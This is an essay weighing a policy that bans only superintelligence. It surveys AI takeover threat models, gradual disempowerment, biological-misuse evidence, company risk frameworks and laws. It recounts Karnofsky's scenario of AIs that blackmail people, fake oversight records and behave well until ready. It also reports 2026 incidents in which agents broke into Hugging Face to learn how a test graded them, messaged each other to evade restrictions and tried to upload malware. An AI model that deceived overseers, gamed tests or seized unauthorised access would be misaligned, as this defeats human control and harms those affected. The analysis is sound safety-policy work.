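A policy that prohibits only superintelligence and allows human-level AI under safeguards works only if the risks of human-level AI are manageable. The case for treating superintelligence as a separate risk doesn't show that they are. Critics make four objections to the policy. The first is that human-level AI, or something weaker, could cause a catastrophe. The second is that people could gradually lose their influence without any superintelligence. The third is that danger depends on how much power an AI has rather than how intelligent it is, and the fourth is that danger peaks just above human level.

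### A large population of human-level AIs

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in the Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs wouldn't have to be smarter than people to overpower them. He supposes that human-level AIs coordinate to overthrow humanity "for some weird reason", and asks only whether they could succeed.

His argument depends mostly on how many AIs there could be. He calculates that the owner of the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more hardware, and they could find ways to run more cheaply, so there might soon be billions of them. He compares them to a huge population of highly skilled humans on another planet who attack us using only the internet.

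Karnofsky expects the AIs to prepare for people trying to switch off the data centers. They might persuade or blackmail people into renting servers for them, or fake the records that show a company what its AIs are doing. Until they were ready, they would mostly behave well, just as revolutionaries avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail. He doesn't think competition between companies would help, because the AIs could side with each other against people.

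Karnofsky's starting number may be too high. Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers at OpenAI is well under 1% of the working-age population, so the AIs might have to grow in number for a long time, during which people could notice a problem. His assumption that the AIs would all coordinate is a bigger weakness. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face worked together against their instructions, but they belonged to one company and were taking the same test, so they are weak evidence that rival companies' AIs would join forces against humanity.

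Supporters of a ban on superintelligence can also accept Karnofsky's argument, as long as the ban treats a vast, cooperating group of AIs as one superintelligence.

### Biological misuse

Misuse is a more direct route to severe harm because a person supplies the bad intentions and the AI needs only the relevant skills. Because an AI's abilities are uneven, it may have those skills long before it reaches human level at everything else. Leading models already outperform experts on some written tests of biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether they help beginners in a real laboratory.

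Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use both the internet and leading AI models without their usual safety filters. For eight weeks the participants worked by themselves on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used isn't known to cause disease. The staff who judged the results didn't know which participants had used AI.

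The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Five people with only the internet did so (6.6%), as did four who also had AI (5.2%), which was not a significant difference. The AI group succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), although this could also be chance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues later combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

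The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. If AI had really doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The result is reasonable evidence that the models didn't turn beginners into competent virologists, but it doesn't rule out that they helped.

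Most of the models participants used were also at least 18 months old by the end of 2026. They included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and participants had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk from leading models, or of what AI could do with tools that automate laboratory work. Trained biologists might also get more out of AI than beginners, because they can recognize its mistakes and ask better questions.

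Nobody has good evidence of how much the best current models would help someone make a biological weapon. If they would help a lot, the right response is to restrict that ability now, in any model that has it. Banning superintelligence could also make sense, because people could change the rules after most attacks but perhaps not after losing control of a superintelligence.

### Losing influence without a takeover

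Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could also lose control of society even if no AI ever tried to take it. They observe that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labor, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. People also influence these systems deliberately, for example by voting or going on strike, but a strike works only if the employer needs the workers.

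AI could weaken people's influence in several steps:

1. AI becomes cheaper or better than people at most work. Companies that keep human workers, or insist on closely supervising their AI, lose business to companies that don't.
2. Less money goes to workers, so they can buy less and businesses have less reason to provide what they want.
3. Governments get most of their revenue by taxing AI profits, and have less reason to represent citizens whose work they no longer depend on.
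4. AI companies use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, which makes the earlier steps harder to reverse.

These steps could begin before AI is good enough to replace people. If students expect AI to take over translation, fewer of them will train as translators, and companies will then have even more reason to use AI.

Every AI in this scenario could do exactly what its owner wants. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions isn't enough. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably on investments or government payments but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs, which could lead to extinction.

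*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose influence. That assumption may not hold, because millions of people who had lost their jobs could still vote for years, and they might elect governments that taxed AI companies heavily or blocked new data centers. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* proposes reforms that would change what the economy rewards, including limits on resource use, a wealth tax and a universal basic income.

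Kulveit and colleagues would expect AI companies to use their wealth to fight such reforms. A basic income would also leave people dependent on a government that no longer needed their work. But the companies' influence would take time to grow, so the outcome may depend on whether voters act early.

This mechanism requires AI that can compete with people in "almost all societal functions", but not superintelligence. The systems of 2026 still fail at too much ordinary work to compete that broadly. The argument is therefore mainly a reason to treat reliable, cheap human-level AI as dangerous even when it is perfectly obedient, and it gives no reason to think that all levels of AI are equally dangerous.

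### Power instead of intelligence

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think superintelligence is a poor guide to policy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. They argue that danger depends on an AI's power to affect the world rather than its intelligence, and that people can decide how much power to give it. For example, a brilliant system that only answers chemistry questions might be less dangerous than a mediocre one that runs a power grid. An opinion piece from ITWeb, a technology news site, similarly says an unreliable AI system can do major harm if it has access and authority but too little oversight.

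They also think that preparing for superintelligence could be harmful. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes their warning that drastic measures to control it would "make things much worse" if AI turns out to be a normal technology. According to Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, they expect any preparations made now to address the wrong problems by the time superintelligence arrives. Jotwell adds that they don't object to laws about the harms of present AI.

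In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan defended this position against the journalist Derek Thompson. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) doubts that AI's risks are normal, because new models can have dangerous abilities that even their developers didn't expect. He thinks this justifies "extraordinary" measures, such as stopping companies from releasing some products. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that trying to control AI like nuclear weapons would have major downsides and wouldn't work for long. Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, while the main techniques for building AI are widely known and other countries can catch up within months. They would rather make society more resilient to attacks. They are more open to testing models before release, which could give defenders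 time to prepare.

They concede that people could misuse AI before it has spread through the economy. Narayanan's expectation that AI will take decades to transform society, which he repeats in Mounk's interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, is therefore little help in predicting how soon criminals could use it.

The loss-of-control incidents of 2026 were a harder test of their view. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) say that the OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face to find out how a test was grading them. Other agents got around restrictions by messaging each other through an old wiki, or tried to upload malicious software to a public code repository. Many AI safety researchers see these incidents as alignment failures that will get worse as agents learn to hide their reasoning. ITWeb suggests that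 the causes may be more ordinary, such as excessive permissions and poor supervision. Kapoor and Narayanan call their position a "middle ground" between the AI safety and cybersecurity communities, and propose company liability and organizational standards, among other measures.

The incidents support part of their argument, because systems well short of superintelligence did real damage that better security might have prevented. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face used their hacking skills to get internet access that OpenAI hadn't given them. If an AI can gain power that nobody gave it, its danger does depend on its abilities, and people's decisions about access matter less as those abilities grow.

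In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan called the normal technology framework correct and useful "unless/until there's a discontinuity". One possible cause is AI that improves itself, though he said he wasn't very worried about it. Making an exception only for discontinuities may be too narrow, since people could also lose control after many small improvements.

Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* argues that the kind of AI that could design a deadly virus might also produce a vaccine against all such viruses, so a ban could prevent both. This is a serious objection to a permanent ban, but it is weaker if less general systems can do much of the same work. AlphaFold, for example, helps biologists but cannot run a company or plan an escape.

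### A peak just above human level

Making an AI safe takes time and money, and may make the AI less useful. Some people call this burden the "safety tax". By one argument, the tax will be highest for mild to moderate superintelligence, meaning AI that is clearly but not yet vastly better than people.

Weak AI needs few safeguards because its mistakes do limited damage. As AI gets more capable, its mistakes become more dangerous and harder to notice, so developers need better safety methods. AI can help develop these methods, but the work takes time. Just above human level, the need for safety may already be very high while the methods are still immature. If AI later solves most of the remaining safety problems, the extra effort needed to make AI safe falls again.

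The following invented figures show how this could work. They give the months of safety research that each level of AI requires, and how many of those months a developer has finished when it can first build that level.

| Level of AI | Research required | Research finished | Safety tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below human level | 6 months | 5 months | 1 month |
| Human level | 18 months | 15 months | 3 months |
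| Mild superintelligence | 48 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| Moderate superintelligence | 72 months | 50 months | 22 months |
| Far beyond human level | 90 months | 88 months | 2 months |

A company four months ahead of its rivals could do the necessary safety work on a human-level system and keep its lead. For a mildly superintelligent system, the work would take so much longer that the company would have to fall 20 months behind, persuade its rivals to wait too, or skip most of the work. The greatest danger may therefore come when safety work takes longest, because companies then have the strongest reason to skip it.

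The weakest assumption is that safety methods eventually catch up. They may not if the AIs that develop them are untrustworthy or make errors that nobody notices. In that case the safety tax would keep rising with capability and never peak.

The tax at the highest capability level is also low only for a developer that has done all the earlier research. A developer that jumped from the first row to the last would have done only 5 of the 90 months of research it needed. So even if the argument is right, building a vastly superhuman AI today would be more dangerous than building a mildly superhuman one.

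If danger peaks just above human level, a ban based on Genewein and colleagues' definition could allow the most dangerous systems, because they count an AI as superintelligent only if it outperforms large organizations of experts. The better response is to set the line low, as the Sanders and Casar bill does.

### Three claims about the line

It is easy to confuse three claims when arguing against separate risk tiers:

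1. There is no sharp boundary between human-level AI and superintelligence.
2. Human-level AI is also dangerous.
3. Superintelligence adds no new danger.

The first claim is plausible. Genewein and colleagues describe intelligence as a continuum, and Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* summarizes one of their essays as saying that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. But the third claim doesn't follow from the first. No exact number of painkillers separates a safe dose from an overdose, yet a whole bottle can destroy someone's liver and one tablet almost never does. Manufacturers still print a maximum dose on the packet, which is useful even though the exact number is somewhat arbitrary.

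The second claim is also plausible, and Karnofsky gives reasons to believe it, as do Kulveit and colleagues. But the third doesn't follow from it either. In March 1945 ordinary bombs killed roughly as many people in Tokyo as the atomic bomb killed in Hiroshima that August. Conventional weapons were clearly dangerous enough to need their own rules, but nuclear weapons still brought a new danger, because a war could now destroy whole countries within hours. Karnofsky accepts that a superintelligence might be able to do things human-level AI can't, such as invent overpowering new weapons, and says only that his worry doesn't depend on this.

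Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* comes closer to the third claim. It supports the second claim by pointing out that software doesn't have to be autonomous to do terrible damage. Drawing on debates about the environment and other technologies, it also argues that new risks usually look much more like old ones than people admit, though it disclaims any special expertise in AI. Experience from those debates is a fair reason to be skeptical of predictions of catastrophe, but it can't show whether people could supervise a system far more capable than themselves.

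The third claim could be false even if the first two are true. Danger could rise smoothly and already be serious at human level, yet people might lose the ability to check an AI's work or stop it only once AI became much more capable. To establish the third claim, critics would have to show that people could still control such an AI, or that nobody can build one. Narayanan and Kapoor come closest by arguing that people can limit an AI's power however intelligent it is, but the agents that broke out of OpenAI's test make that harder to assume.

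Someone who accepts only the first two claims therefore has good reason to want strong safeguards on human-level AI and to set the limit for superintelligence well below the point where control might fail, but those claims don't justify having no limit at all.

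## How companies and governments grade AI risk

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind grade each model separately in areas such as biology and hacking, and add safeguards when it crosses a threshold in one of them. None of the three has a risk tier for human-level AI or for superintelligence. Laws on advanced AI mostly classify models by how much computing power developers used to train them. Company leaders and politicians have also proposed limits on superintelligence, but nobody has settled how a developer would know that its next model would be superintelligent.

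### Thresholds by field

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) proposes basing tiers on expected harm, which combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. For example, a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5% chance unacceptable. The nuclear and aviation industries work this way. AI companies instead mostly test what a model can do, because that is much easier to measure than the chance that someone will cause a disaster with it.

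OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels of capability in each of three fields:

| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a threat with connected equipment and no human help |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Finds unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and exploits them without human help |
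| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research |

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at the High level and while it is still developing one at the Critical level. An internal group judges whether the safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI's management makes the final decision.

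Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework works much the same way. Its September 2025 version sets "critical capability levels" for weapons of mass destruction, hacking, harmful manipulation and AI research. When a model reaches one of them, the company has to protect the model's parameters from theft and show that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level before release. For the most advanced levels in AI research, it also has to do this before large-scale internal use.

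Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tied its thresholds to "AI Safety Levels", or sets of safeguards. In May 2025, the company applied the third level to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people with basic technical knowledge make biological weapons. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, committing to regular public reports on risk but dropping its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards fell short.

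All three companies write their own thresholds and grade their own models. Caputo and colleagues call the choice of an acceptable risk level a political question, which governments have so far left to the companies.

### How Astra reached the Critical level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model still in development. It based this on a few days of test results and expert opinion. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited both Astra and the Hugging Face break-in as reasons to strengthen monitoring and containment at every stage of training. The new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power required, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging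 Face breach* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model at the Critical level.

Astra isn't a superintelligence by any of the usual definitions, since it fails at more than half of the workflows on AutomationBench. Under a rule that covered only superintelligence, OpenAI could have trained and sold it without special precautions. If the rule had covered AGI, people would have argued about whether Astra qualified. OpenAI decided that Astra's hacking abilities called for more protection without relying on either label.

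The two levels also cover different dangers. Criminals can't easily misuse a model until they have access to it, so safeguards at release may be enough to prevent misuse. But a model that can break into well-defended systems by itself might also break out of its developer's systems, so it could be dangerous even during training. OpenAI's framework already has something like the two levels of risk that supporters of a superintelligence ban want, but a model can reach the higher level even if it is bad at office work.

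Grading by field has weaknesses too. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, called the High threshold for hacking vague and pointed out that AI might give human hackers an enormous boost well before it automated their work. It also said that the Critical threshold "sounds extremely high". Astra reached the Critical threshold less than 17 months after OpenAI published the 2025 version. The framework has no higher level, so a model a hundred times better at hacking would get the same grade.

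A company can also leave out a capability that turns out to matter. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025, the year before AI beat elite debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Caputo and colleagues add that capability tests can miss risks from a model whose abilities are uneven, and that they show only the least a model can do, because a better-designed test might bring out more. A superintelligence would presumably cross every listed threshold, and it might also have dangerous abilities that nobody had thought to list.

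### Why the AI research thresholds matter most

The thresholds for AI research come closest to showing that superintelligence is approaching, because they measure a model's ability to do the work most likely to produce it. Skill in another field, such as virology, does not necessarily enable a model to help build a better one.

OpenAI has two alternative tests for the Critical level in this field. One is a research agent that outperforms human scientists, which is close to the AI Futures Project's "superhuman AI researcher". In the original *AI 2027* calculation, superintelligence followed that milestone in less than six months. Even a year would be a short time to invent and test the safeguards.

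The other test is whether AI lets OpenAI produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keep that up for several months. This would give a rather late warning, because after three months at five times the 2024 pace, OpenAI would have made 15 months' worth of progress.

Google DeepMind's highest threshold is AI that can do all the work of any of its AI research teams at about the same cost. Anthropic's 2025 policy had two thresholds. The lower one, AI that could replace an entry-level researcher working remotely, is roughly a test for human-level AI in a single job. The higher one, AI that dramatically accelerated progress, is a test for an intelligence explosion.

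Chan and colleagues think the productivity gains from automated research are still too small to trigger an explosion, but that the gains from newer systems are probably getting close. To detect the start of one, they want governments to consider requiring companies to report what share of research contributions comes from AI and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient. These figures describe a company's whole research operation, so testing a single model wouldn't reveal them.

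Even a good threshold for automated AI research could miss a superintelligence that arose another way, such as from a very large training run or a huge group of cooperating copies. It could also give a false alarm if automated research soon ran short of computing power for experiments.

### What the law measures

Laws on the most advanced AI use figures that officials can check more easily than intelligence:

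| Law | What triggers it | Harms it names |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | More than 10^25 FLOP of training, at which point the law presumes "systemic risk" | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | More than 10^26 operations of training, with extra duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million a year | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from causes that include AI-assisted weapons, cyberattacks by AI and AI evading its developer's control |

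New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses much the same triggers as California's law. These laws determine who has to comply by computing power and revenue, and they require those developers to assess the named harms. None of them depends on whether a model counts as AGI or superintelligence.

The law can make a company consider more risks than its own framework covers. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. The document has sections on harmful manipulation and loss of control, neither of which is among the three fields in the Preparedness Framework.

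Fixed compute thresholds become outdated as algorithms improve. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. It will be well below California's threshold and just above the EU's, though just as dangerous. The European Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk on other grounds, which partly solves this problem.

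### Proposals to limit superintelligence

In "Governance of superintelligence", published in May 2023, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority for superintelligence, like the one that inspects nuclear facilities. It would oversee projects above some threshold of capability or computing power, though they didn't say where the threshold should be. Less capable models would be exempt from this kind of regulation. The three also suggested that leading developers could agree to limit how much AI improved each year.

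The Statement on Superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 petition, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. Unlike the permanent ban in the Sanders and Casar bill, this one could be lifted once there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably. But the statement doesn't specify how many scientists make a consensus or how a regulator would recognize a superintelligence before a company finished building it.

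MIRI's draft treaty, published in November 2025, avoids that problem by setting the limit far lower. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require monitoring of smaller ones down to 10^22, and make owners register even fairly small clusters of AI chips. GPT-4, released in 2023, was trained with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP according to outside estimates, 20 times the limit. The treaty would therefore prevent companies from training new models with that much compute, and would probably rule out human-level AI along with superintelligence.

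Two proposals of 30 November 2026 come from companies that want to continue developing AI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people, which could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. It argues that even a perfectly aligned AI "may also be beyond our control" if it vastly exceeds people's understanding. This is a significant concession from a developer, because it implies that solving alignment wouldn't be enough to keep people in control. OpenAI doesn't give a number for the limit. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have, although the company's 2023 proposal was fairly specific about an international authority.

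Amodei (2026) proposes a law to limit the speed of AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Governments would require risk assessments, independent testing and outside evaluators inside each company, and developers would have to meet higher safety standards before training more capable models. Gupta reports in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* that developers would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor. Amodei compares this delay to a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

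The waiting period would set a legal minimum for what Ord calls the generation time. If training takes three months and the wait adds two or three more, new models could feed their improvements back into research only about twice a year. That would rule out the most extreme takeoffs without anyone having to define superintelligence. But it wouldn't limit how much each model could improve on the last, and older models could keep doing research during the wait.

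Amodei calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get there first. Casar replied that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei also wants governments to be able to block models that fail safety tests, so the two differ mainly on whether any amount of testing should be enough to permit superintelligence.

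### Knowing before the line

Testing a superintelligence only after it is built could be too late. Caputo and colleagues recommend assigning a model to a risk tier before training starts, based on its expected capabilities, and reassessing it through to release. A limit on superintelligence would therefore need to use a measure that developers can forecast before training.

OpenAI's candidate is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

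**Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p)**

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and Σ means adding up the logarithms of these probabilities. Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most new abilities come from better prediction, so progress on perplexity is a good guide to progress in general. Mint's *Explained* reports that he wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. He thinks AI could help make fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, possibly faster than monitoring can improve.

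Developers can often predict a large training run's perplexity from smaller runs, so a limit based on perplexity would give them some warning. It would also take better algorithms into account, which a limit on compute does not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher who considers perplexity a much better guide than compute for this reason. Mowshowitz calls it a good candidate for one of several measures.

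Pachocki himself lists serious problems with it. Companies test on different texts, so their figures aren't directly comparable. InfoCom adds that outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published. Perplexity also doesn't measure the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step, which can be very large. A company could stay within the limit and still make its AI much more capable by letting it reason longer or running more copies.

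Nobody knows the lowest possible perplexity either, because some text is inherently unpredictable. Suppose the floor is 4. Lowering perplexity from 8 to 7.9 would close 2.5% of the remaining gap, but lowering it from 4.2 to 4.1 would close half. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence, so a limit set there would have to be very precise because mistakes would matter most.

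Compute is easier to measure. Before a training run begins, its developer knows roughly how much compute it will use, and inspectors can look for large collections of chips without trusting the company's tests. But the same amount of compute produces better models every year. If efficiency keeps tripling annually, in three years 10^24 FLOP will achieve what takes 2.7 × 10^25 today, which is more than GPT-4 used. MIRI's draft would therefore also restrict research into more efficient training.

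Compute limits are therefore best for keeping developers well away from superintelligence, though they also ban many systems that are nowhere near it. They work poorly for letting developers stop just short of superintelligence. Limits based on perplexity might eventually do that better, but researchers would first have to find out what perplexity level corresponds to AI that people can no longer monitor.

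### The White House's "super intelligence"

The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general, which makes all this harder to discuss. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, contains no limit on superintelligence in Bostrom's sense. The companies promised four layers of control over their models: monitoring, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent outside auditor and a committee of the board. The accord is voluntary, and Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that it doesn't set a single testing method or appoint a common auditor. The signatories say only that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

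Five days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. The force is due to report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Someone who knows only the older meaning of "superintelligence" might expect the report to be mainly about machines that outthink humanity.

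The president's order to use the new term applies only to communications and documents that aren't part of a statute. An agency could therefore call the same program "super intelligence" in a press release and "artificial intelligence" in a legal filing.

Confusion over what "super intelligence" means could affect legislation as well as headlines. Poll respondents who support it may have better medical software in mind, while those who oppose it may be thinking of human extinction. If Congress combined the administration's broad definition with the Sanders and Casar ban, the resulting law would prohibit even software that recommends films.
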